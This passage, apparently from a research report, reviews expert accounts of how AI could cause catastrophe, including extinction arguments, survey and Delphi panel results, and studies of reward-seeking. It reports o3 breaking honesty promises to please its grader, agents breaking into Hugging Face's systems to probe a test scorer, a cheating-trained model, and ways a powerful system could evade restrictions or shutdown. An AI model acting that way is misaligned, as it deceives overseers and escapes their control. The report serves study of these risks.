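Other specialists would deny that an AI system needs an objective of causing extinction. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, set out an argument in which extinction is a by-product of some other goal. They call its conclusion Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The "law" is a hypothesis: virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. The argument for it has four steps:

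1. Any attempt to specify what people value will be imperfect, because concepts such as happiness, or even being alive, are hard to define formally.
2. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to disrupt the world around it, because it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. People depend on their bodies and their environment, so enough disruption would kill them. They would also resist it, which gives the system a reason to remove them first.
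4. Restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful system. It could act through people, copy itself, tamper with the restrictions or do something that nobody foresaw.

Kovarik and colleagues ask what a mathematical model or simulation would have to contain to test this argument, and they take no position on whether the argument is right. In their example, Alice has aimed a rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test Bob's claim, however accurate it is otherwise.

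By the same reasoning, a model for testing the extinction argument has to let an agent modify or dismantle almost any part of its surroundings, and it needs an outcome that represents human extinction. Harm can't be a basic element of the model, as it would be if the agent had one button marked "help" and another marked "harm". The model also has to include at least one of the ways around a restriction. The boat-racing game from Carlsmith's examples doesn't qualify because nothing in it represents the survival of humanity, although the boat can crash and one could imagine that this kills its captain.

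A rigorous theoretical answer would also require a model simple enough for experts to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is one. They can do this for some versions of poker. They can't do it for the real world, which has every feature on the list, and each feature they add to a simple model makes the proof harder. The alternative is to experiment with real systems, but a realistic experiment may require building the kind of AI that would be dangerous if the argument is right. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to show whether the danger is real.

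They show that a suitable model would need many features, not that such a model is impossible. They also assume unlimited powers of optimisation, which may never exist, so their analysis doesn't establish how capable a system would have to be to cause harm. They suggest splitting the question into parts that simpler models can handle, such as when an agent would seek power, which Tarsney has studied. Reassuring results face the same difficulty, because a simple model in which AI turns out to be harmless may also leave out necessary features.

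### The missing mechanism and the chess reply

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he calls the subject "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, and says the questions left it unclear what the imagined AI could do, and when. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before answering, and points out that nobody asks them to back up their predictions.

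Van Erven also thinks such talk obscures more urgent problems. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether a mechanism exists.

A common reply, which the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has made many times, compares humanity to an amateur playing against the best chess program. The amateur can be almost certain of losing without being able to say how, because if he could predict the program's moves, he could play as well as it does. In the same way, the reply goes, people can expect to lose a conflict with a much more capable AI system without knowing what it would do.

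This is a fair answer to anyone who demands the exact moves. Chess players often predict results without predicting moves. The Elo system rates players on their past results and uses no information about openings or tactics. Under this system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and a player rated 800 points above should score about 99%.

The chess analogy relies on a long record of games, and no such record exists for contests between AI systems and humanity. Chess also gives both players the same pieces. A weaker player who starts with enough extra pieces can be expected to win, and people would start with the power stations, the armies and the switches on the data centres. Whether they would still have that advantage when it mattered depends on how much control they had handed over by then, which the analogy does not cover. Kovarik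 and colleagues make the related point that the mathematical model of chess is a good model of the game but a poor one of a war between two medieval kingdoms.

The analogy has a bigger gap than any of these. The rules of chess make the players opponents, but one of the main things specialists disagree about is whether an AI system would be humanity's opponent. That depends on misalignment and on whether misaligned systems would seek power. Van Erven's missing mechanism therefore has two parts: why there would be a conflict, and how people would lose it. The chess reply deals only with the second. Carlsmith's report deals mostly with the first, which RAND's researchers deliberately left out.

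The chess analogy is also of limited practical use, because the only remedy it supports is not building advanced AI. It doesn't help a government that is going to allow some advanced AI decide whether to spend money on audits, access limits or better training methods. A survey respondent who offered only this analogy would not have described a causal chain, although they would have given a reasonable explanation of why the end of the chain is hard to describe.

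### Two accounts that emphasise other links

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think much of this debate focuses on the wrong part of the pathway. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes what an AI system is able to do from what it has the power to do. A system's abilities affect the world only after organisations adopt it, change their working practices around it and give it authority. Electricity took decades to transform factories for similar reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes would be most serious, because a company has little reason to let a system make important decisions until the system has handled smaller ones reliably.

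Narayanan and Kapoor see deployment as the most important link. In their view, even a misaligned system does limited damage if people monitor it, audit it and restrict what it can access, which are familiar methods from other kinds of engineering. Someone who accepts this would spend less on giving systems the right goals and more on these defences. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about systemic risks from AI, such as inequality and the concentration of power.

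Jan Kulveit and colleagues also moved the emphasis away from a single rogue system in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), but reached a much darker conclusion. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to look after people. For example, a state that gets most of its income from AI companies can ignore a general strike more easily than one that relies on taxes from wages.

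This is one possible version of the step missing from Chin's flowchart. Unemployed people could still vote, but they would have less money to campaign with and no labour to withhold. The companies that replaced them would have more influence over the rules. Every decision along the way might be voluntary and sensible for whoever made it. No AI system would have to deceive anyone or seek power, so making each system obey its owner would not prevent the outcome.

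These two accounts disagree mainly about institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on companies, courts and regulators to slow AI down and contain its failures. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken the pressures that keep those institutions responsive to people. Evidence on jobs can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns only whether AI replaces workers, the first step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Whether governments become less responsive as they depend less on workers is a question for political scientists and historians as much as for AI researchers.

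### Direct evidence on how unintended goals arise

The link from training to an unintended goal has the most new evidence. Some of it comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, published in July 2026 by Axel Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. A model that does what its developers want and a model that seeks high scores usually behave identically, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers used invented documents to change what the model believed about its grader.

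In the test of whether OpenAI's o3 would keep a promise to be honest, a version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents stating that its grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it expected to score well. The documents had not made an honest model dishonest, because it already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any.

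The researchers also ran comparisons without the grader, in which the preferences of other authorities conflicted. The model's responses to these changed little during training, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply more influenced by whatever text they had been given.

The result may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers publish versions from before and after this type of training. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project on a different model with different training, so it doesn't refute the o3 finding, but it is evidence against the idea that such training always produces reward-seeking.

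Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory's planned experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder reported OpenAI's early explanation that the agents were trying to steal the solutions. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and an outside researcher later spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) then revised that explanation, saying that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

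Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. So a false belief about the grader appears to have shaped what they did, much as in Højmark's experiments. That is harder to square with the fact that some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do that.

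METR based its conclusion on the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning. The records were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR's account of the motive is therefore an inference, though a much better informed one than the first reports.

The incident is also relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, and the barrier failed. This shows that a leading AI company can get restrictions on access wrong, though not that such restrictions are useless.

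Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment that Anthropic researchers ran in August 2026. They deliberately trained a version of the company's Claude model on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model then cheated in other graded tasks, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless the researchers made such a request look like a graded task. If this holds for other models, whether a model that cheats will also do dangerous things depends partly on whether the situation looks like a graded task.

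### Measuring what training selects for

METR wants companies to investigate how motives like these arise from training. They could start from two recent pieces of theory about reinforcement learning, the kind of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found that they could describe such training with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form, the equation is:

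change in the average of a trait = covariance of the trait with fitness ÷ average fitness

"Fitness" here is the factor by which training favours an output. The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait tend to have above-average fitness. For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at a coding problem and reasons about what the grader will accept in four of them. Three of those four pass, and so do three of the other six. Training then gives each passing attempt twice the weight of a failing one, so the six passes have a total weight of 12 and the four failures have 4. The attempts that reasoned about the grader have 7 of the total 16, so their share has risen from 40% to about 44%.

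The equation also gives a rise of 3.75 percentage points, which is the covariance (0.06) divided by the average fitness (1.6). Nobody rewarded the model for thinking about the grader, but the habit spread because it happened to accompany success. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. When they trained real language models, their estimates closely matched the changes they observed.

On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. The aim is to replace verbal arguments about misalignment with measurements, so that developers can change its causes. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work across many kinds of task. Reward-seeking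 is one such strategy, because working out what the grader rewards helps with nearly every type of test, while a trick for passing one type helps only with that type. An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, had pointed to the same conclusion.

For a long time, the claim that training could instil an unintended goal rested mainly on argument and on small examples like the boat race. Researchers can now measure some of the process in large models and make testable predictions about it. They can do this much less for the later links. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists abilities that would have to improve a great deal before AI could escape human control, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting attempts to shut it down. Researchers can test for each of these abilities separately, but they cannot run a trial in which humanity permanently loses power.

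### The limits of looking inside a model

Nearly all this evidence comes from what models do and what they write while reasoning, and both can mislead. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may act on an unstated belief about its grader. They also found cases where a model recognised their test and chose the answer it expected the testers to prefer.

A more direct method would be to examine the calculations inside the model. Interpretability research attempts this by trying to work out what the billions of numbers in a trained network do. If it succeeded completely, researchers could check whether a system had an unintended goal without guessing from its behaviour. It has had some success. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that models reasoned about graders in ways that showed up only in their internal activity. But nobody can fully explain how a large model works.

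A specialist can therefore explain how training might give a system the wrong goal, and can often detect signs that it has. But even the people who built a particular model can't yet fully trace how its internal calculations produce its behavior.

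## Expert panels on which pathways are most likely

A test of what the public knows about AI harm needs an expert account to score the answers against, but specialists have written several accounts that differ. Panels that ask many specialists the same questions give some idea of how widely specialists share each account. No pathway has come close to majority support in the panels held since 2020, although part of the apparent disagreement comes from how the researchers divided the subject.

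### Five scenarios in 2020

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then divide 100% among the ways it might have happened. There were five scenarios and an "other" option:

- A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to take over the world. The survey called this "Superintelligence", after the book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that made it famous.
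- Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence. Once they are capable enough, people die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
- People fight a war that leads to catastrophe, and it would not have done so without developments in AI.
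- Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Few respondents found the scenarios about equally likely, even though the medians were similar. Almost two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, while every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Answers differed from the mean by 9 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the scenario. The average difference would have been about 28 points if respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different answer, so they disagreed a good deal but were far from polarised.

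The respondents were also unsure of their own answers. Their median certainty was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die).

The 20% for "other" complicates tests of the public's understanding. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind. A few were variations on the five, but most had never appeared in any public write-up, so people outside the field could not have learned about them and a scorer would have had nothing to check their answers against.

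Respondents agreed more about the early links. The first three scenarios all involve AI systems with goals that people did not intend, and the median respondent gave the three a combined 50%. The scenarios differ in how fast the systems improve, how many systems there are and what the unintended goals are. An expert diagram could therefore show the shared links once and then branch.

These answers are now mainly of historical interest. The respondents gave them before ChatGPT existed, and most of the alternatives to the Superintelligence scenario had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. 69% said they had already lowered their probability for that scenario since entering the field, possibly because they had come to think something else would happen first.

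### Why concerned experts and sceptical forecasters disagreed

Everyone in the 2020 survey worked on AI risk. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 such experts, the "concerned" group, and 11 people who doubted the danger, and published the results in 2024. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts but are not necessarily experts in the subject. Both groups read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

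At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, still more than 150 times apart. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments they had heard.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which the institute took as moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not explain their disagreement. Someone who commented on the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's position left out that group's own first point, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. Even so, the sceptics could describe much of a pathway to which they gave roughly a 1 in 800 chance.

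The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the strongest candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute calculated that learning the answer to even one of the best questions would probably close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

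Both groups accepted the first step of the pathway. They put the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%. The Forecasting Research Institute traced much of their disagreement to what would happen around and after that point:

- how long it would take AI to move far beyond human ability in every relevant field
- how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction
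- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI system
- how well society would respond to the danger

On the first item, when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The groups were closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, with the concerned group at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how bad the outcomes would be and when they would happen.

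The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A causal pathway to human extinction is such an argument, so a sceptic can follow every step and still discount the conclusion.

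The project had only 22 participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody knows how to obtain good forecasts of very unlikely events, so the very low probability estimates could be too high or too low.

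The collaboration focused on whether AI would cause a catastrophe. Even members of the same group disagreed about which dangers were most likely, and the institute left that question for future research.

### The 2026 Delphi study

A much larger panel, of 272 experts from 37 countries, has since compared the 24 categories of risk in the AI Risk Repository. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports this Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. This one had three rounds, from September to November 2025.

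For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it could cause in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this first assuming that governments and organisations would take no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that they would take "pragmatic", cost-effective ones. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

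On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome without new measures. With pragmatic measures, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity, plus misalignment. The last column is this report's interpretation of where each category belongs in a causal chain.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With pragmatic measures | Place in a causal chain |
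|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | An ability that somebody, or the system itself, still has to use |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | A deliberate act |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | A result, which can cause further harm |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | The system's goal |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | A background condition |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | An output that has to mislead someone first |

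Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to pick up to three risks that concerned them most. Only 26.8% chose the top category, weapons and cyberattacks, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). If every expert had picked three categories at random, each category would have been chosen by about 12.5% of them, so even the most popular choice received about twice the share expected by chance.

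Experts' concern about a risk did not always match its estimated severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity. This may be partly because experts could pick concerns from all 24 risks, including those outside their own field.

### One chain under several headings

These scattered choices probably exaggerate the disagreement, because the categories describe different parts of the same events. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* quotes Peter Slattery, one of the Delphi researchers, calling competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Similarly, one panellist described competition as upstream of many other risks, another called governance failure a direct cause of other harms, and a third thought interactions between AI agents were more a catalyst than a risk of their own.

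Suppose two companies are racing to release a new model and no regulator checks either one. The winner's model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software, and criminals use it to shut down hospitals in several countries. An expert who feared this could classify it under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, or weapons and cyberattacks. Two experts who both feared it could pick different categories, use their remaining choices on other worries, and appear to disagree completely.

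Conversely, experts can choose the same category for different reasons. The definition of dangerous capabilities covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures. In comments on this category, one panellist cited AI-equipped drones in the Russia-Ukraine war, while another worried about specialised biology models. On misalignment, one panellist expected many narrow systems to do limited damage as each pursued something like profit or user engagement. Another feared that a misaligned system would go undetected and launch sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A third doubted that today's AI could form its own goals.

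Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different causal pathways to the same level of harm. They say they chose the 24 categories partly because their designers meant them not to overlap, but concede that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon plausibly fits two of them. The probabilities should not be added together, because one catastrophe could count under several categories. The researchers also did not ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen.

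The written comments come closer to causal explanations than the ratings do. One panellist argued that power would stay concentrated because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to profit from it, which lets them develop more. Competition law is one recognisable way to intervene in that loop. But the researchers published only three to five comments per risk, chosen partly for clarity and for naming a specific mechanism, so we know that some experts can explain a pathway but not how many.

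### What counted as a catastrophe

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, lists the finding about 18 of the 24 risks as its first takeaway. Financial losses of $100 billion, a worldwide collapse of democracy or more than a million deaths would each count as "catastrophic", but many readers will picture mass death when they see the word.

The financial threshold is much easier to reach. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing. In other comments, losses of $20 billion a year from fraud or cyberattacks were considered enough, presumably because they add up to $100 billion over five years. An expert who read the scale this way could give a high probability of catastrophe while expecting nothing worse than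 large financial losses from computer crime.

The definition explains much of the gap between these figures and those from forecasting tournaments. Saeri and colleagues mention tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those are for events that would kill about 800 million people. They also admit that the harms within their top level may not be equally bad, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

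The threshold also changes what a good answer should explain. Explaining how AI could cost people $100 billion might take two or three steps, all familiar from today's frauds. An account of how it could kill a million people has to include a cause on that scale, such as a weapon or the failure of a vital system, and the reason nobody stopped it.

Selection may have raised the estimates as well. Only 163 of the 826 invited experts completed the survey, and people worried about AI may be more willing to spend time on three rounds of questions. The experts also rated only risks in their own fields, which they may take more seriously than outsiders do.

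### Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*), so experts' answers can be compared with those of other people. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the main results.

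One question was whether, before the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035.

Superforecasters were the more worried group here, although most of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration were superforecasters too. The results are compatible because the outcomes differ so much in scale. A single plane crash can kill more than 50 people, and someone can think an accident of that size is likely while regarding human extinction as extremely improbable.

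The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems that use AI came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. An infrastructure error can happen without a malicious person or a system with an unintended goal. AI takeover is not among these leading answers, which is unsurprising because the threshold is so low that many smaller disasters would reach it first.

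Experts gave much lower estimates for an AI-related disaster that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and those estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert put the chance of such a disaster by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

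In the written reasons for their estimates, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected these to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The groups had also disagreed in 2023 about a similar question, how well society would respond.

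Another dispute was about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Assuming AI improves quickly, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to it. People who gave a high share argued that AI is becoming involved in nearly every route to disaster, while others regarded the main non-AI dangers as separate. If a terrorist designed a virus with a chatbot's help, for example, two experts could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether to call it an AI catastrophe or a biological one.

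Respondents gave more concrete reasons for expecting more cybercrime. They wrote that deepfakes, automated selection of victims and personalised messages would increase fraud, and that attackers would benefit more than defenders because old computer systems and human habits are hard to change. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, or $46 billion if it is slow. These totals include crimes that don't involve AI, but they show that losses from ordinary crime could quickly reach $100 billion if a panellist in the Delphi study added them up over five years.

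The public's 35% is harder to interpret. It is lower than the experts' 62%, so ordinary people are not more alarmed than experts about every kind of AI risk. But one person may have given a low number because they trust engineers to catch errors in a power grid, and another because they couldn't think of any way for AI to kill 50 people. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the most common mechanisms for all forecasters together, without separate lists for the public and the experts. The gap may or may not come from a difference in knowledge of how AI could cause harm.

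### Agreement and correctness

A panel's average forecast hides both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all of LEAP's questions, each accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts. Part of the spread in such forecasts would therefore remain even if the experts came to agree.

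Agreement among the experts would not prove them right. One Delphi panellist changed their scores for competition after reading other people's comments and concluding that many severe harms could begin with companies cutting corners on safety. The panellist may have learned something true or may have been drawn towards a popular opinion, and the scores would look the same either way. Specialists also read many of the same papers, so many of them can make the same mistake.

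LEAP's forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to check. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. But even a good record on such forecasts would not show that the same experts are right about the steps from a capable system to a disaster. Experiments on individual steps, such as the work on reward-seeking, are more informative about those than polling experts again.

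Saeri and colleagues suggest that more collaborations between opponents might resolve what their own method could not. The 2023 attempt barely changed either side's views, but it identified the links they disagreed about, which is more useful for scoring the public's understanding than a consensus figure would be. The Forecasting Research Institute has also worked on trees of conditional probabilities, which give the likelihood of one event if another has happened. A panel that filled in such a tree would show where specialists disagree, much as Carlsmith's premises do for one person.

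Until then, an expert diagram for testing the public's understanding has to combine the existing panels' findings. It could include with some confidence that rivalry leads companies to release AI systems too early, that criminals can use those systems for cyberattacks, and that fast progress leaves less time to respond. It would have to mark three questions as disputed: how often AI systems will acquire dangerous goals, whether they could kill everyone, and whether early accidents would prompt governments to act in time.

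## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

Most people who build or study AI do not specialise in its risks. They design training methods, build products or apply AI to another science, and they can do this well without working through an argument about how AI might cause a catastrophe. Journalists and governments still ask them for explanations, and the same people would build many of the safeguards.

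Surveys of AI researchers have covered which terms they know, which arguments they accept, what worries them and how likely they think a catastrophe is. Nobody seems to have asked a large group of them to explain, step by step, how advanced AI could cause harm. Long interviews come closer to testing this knowledge, but there are few of them and they cover only part of the subject.

### Which terms researchers know

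The most direct evidence comes from Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading conference. About 10% responded, and the final sample was 111. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also held.

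Respondents rated their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table shows how many chose one of the two lowest answers.

| Concept | Never heard of it or only heard of it, all respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem (getting AI to reliably pursue human values and interests) | 33% | 30% |
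| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (the idea that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 80% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression (a standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes) | 2% | 0% |
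| Empirical risk minimisation (choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training examples) | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields (a way to represent how variables depend on each other) | 41% | 44% |

Field's detailed results show that 21% of the experts knew the concept of instrumental convergence fairly well or well, and another 16% must have known it a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and the share could have been much higher, because Field combines people who had never heard of it with those who had only heard of it. This does not match Field's summary, which gives 21% as the share who had heard of the concept. The shares who knew the other safety concepts fairly well or well were 47% for the alignment problem, 23% for scalable oversight and 8% for coherent extrapolated volition.

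The machine-learning half of the table is a reason to interpret the safety half cautiously. Empirical risk minimisation is roughly what many machine-learning researchers do every day, yet 43% of the respondents barely knew the term, if at all. Many of them must know the idea without the name. The same could be true of instrumental convergence, since a researcher can notice that more computing power would help an AI agent with almost any task without having read the philosophers who named the idea.

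The illusion of explanatory depth may also have inflated these self-ratings, because Field did not ask anyone to explain the concepts.

### Knowing the term and accepting the idea

At most 37% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" even a little, but 51% agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI. So at least 14% accepted one of the idea's standard predictions without knowing the term.

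Answering "spontaneously emerge" doesn't show whether respondents could explain why it would happen. The survey didn't separate those who think any intelligent being will fear death, as animals do, from those who could give Carlsmith's argument.

Field also reports average agreement with each statement by profession, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
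|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The professions gave similar answers on whether AI will try to preserve itself, but very different ones on whether people could turn it off anyway. If this pattern is real, ordinary AI researchers disagree with safety researchers less about what an AI system would want than about whether people could still correct it, which is a later step in the pathway to harm. But the averages for safety researchers are all consistent with a group of only seven people, so this is weak evidence at best.

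Field found that opinions tended to fall into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could turn them off and that the risks were overstated. They also tended to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected self-preservation drives and thought that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

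These are tendencies, and many respondents did not fit neatly into either bundle. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, because people can exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention.

### Whether unfamiliarity causes scepticism

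Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. The more familiar respondents were with instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23 squared). Because the survey had few respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.4 and almost zero.

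Some of Field's other comparisons look more dramatic. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight fairly well or well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. However, the first group was only 23% of the 111 respondents, or about 26 people, of whom about four agreed.

The causation could also run the other way. People who already fear that AI will escape human control have a reason to read about it and will pick up the terms, while people who think the idea is silly probably will not read about it. In that case, teaching sceptics the terms would not make them worry.

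The safety researchers make the correlation even harder to interpret, because knowing these terms and taking the risks seriously are both part of their work. If they averaged 3.5 on Field's 0-to-4 familiarity scale and everyone else averaged a little over 1, that gap alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.15 to −0.2, most of the observed effect, even if familiarity made no difference to opinions within either group. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would be an easy way to check.

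A much larger survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, provides some evidence against Field's suggestion. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Katja Grace, who led the survey, later looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median was also 5%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

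If unfamiliarity made people sceptical, this group should have given a lower number. The test is imperfect, because people can think about a subject without knowing its literature, and two groups can have the same median but differ in the rest of their answers. Still, it had many more respondents than Field's survey and did not depend on whether they knew particular terms.

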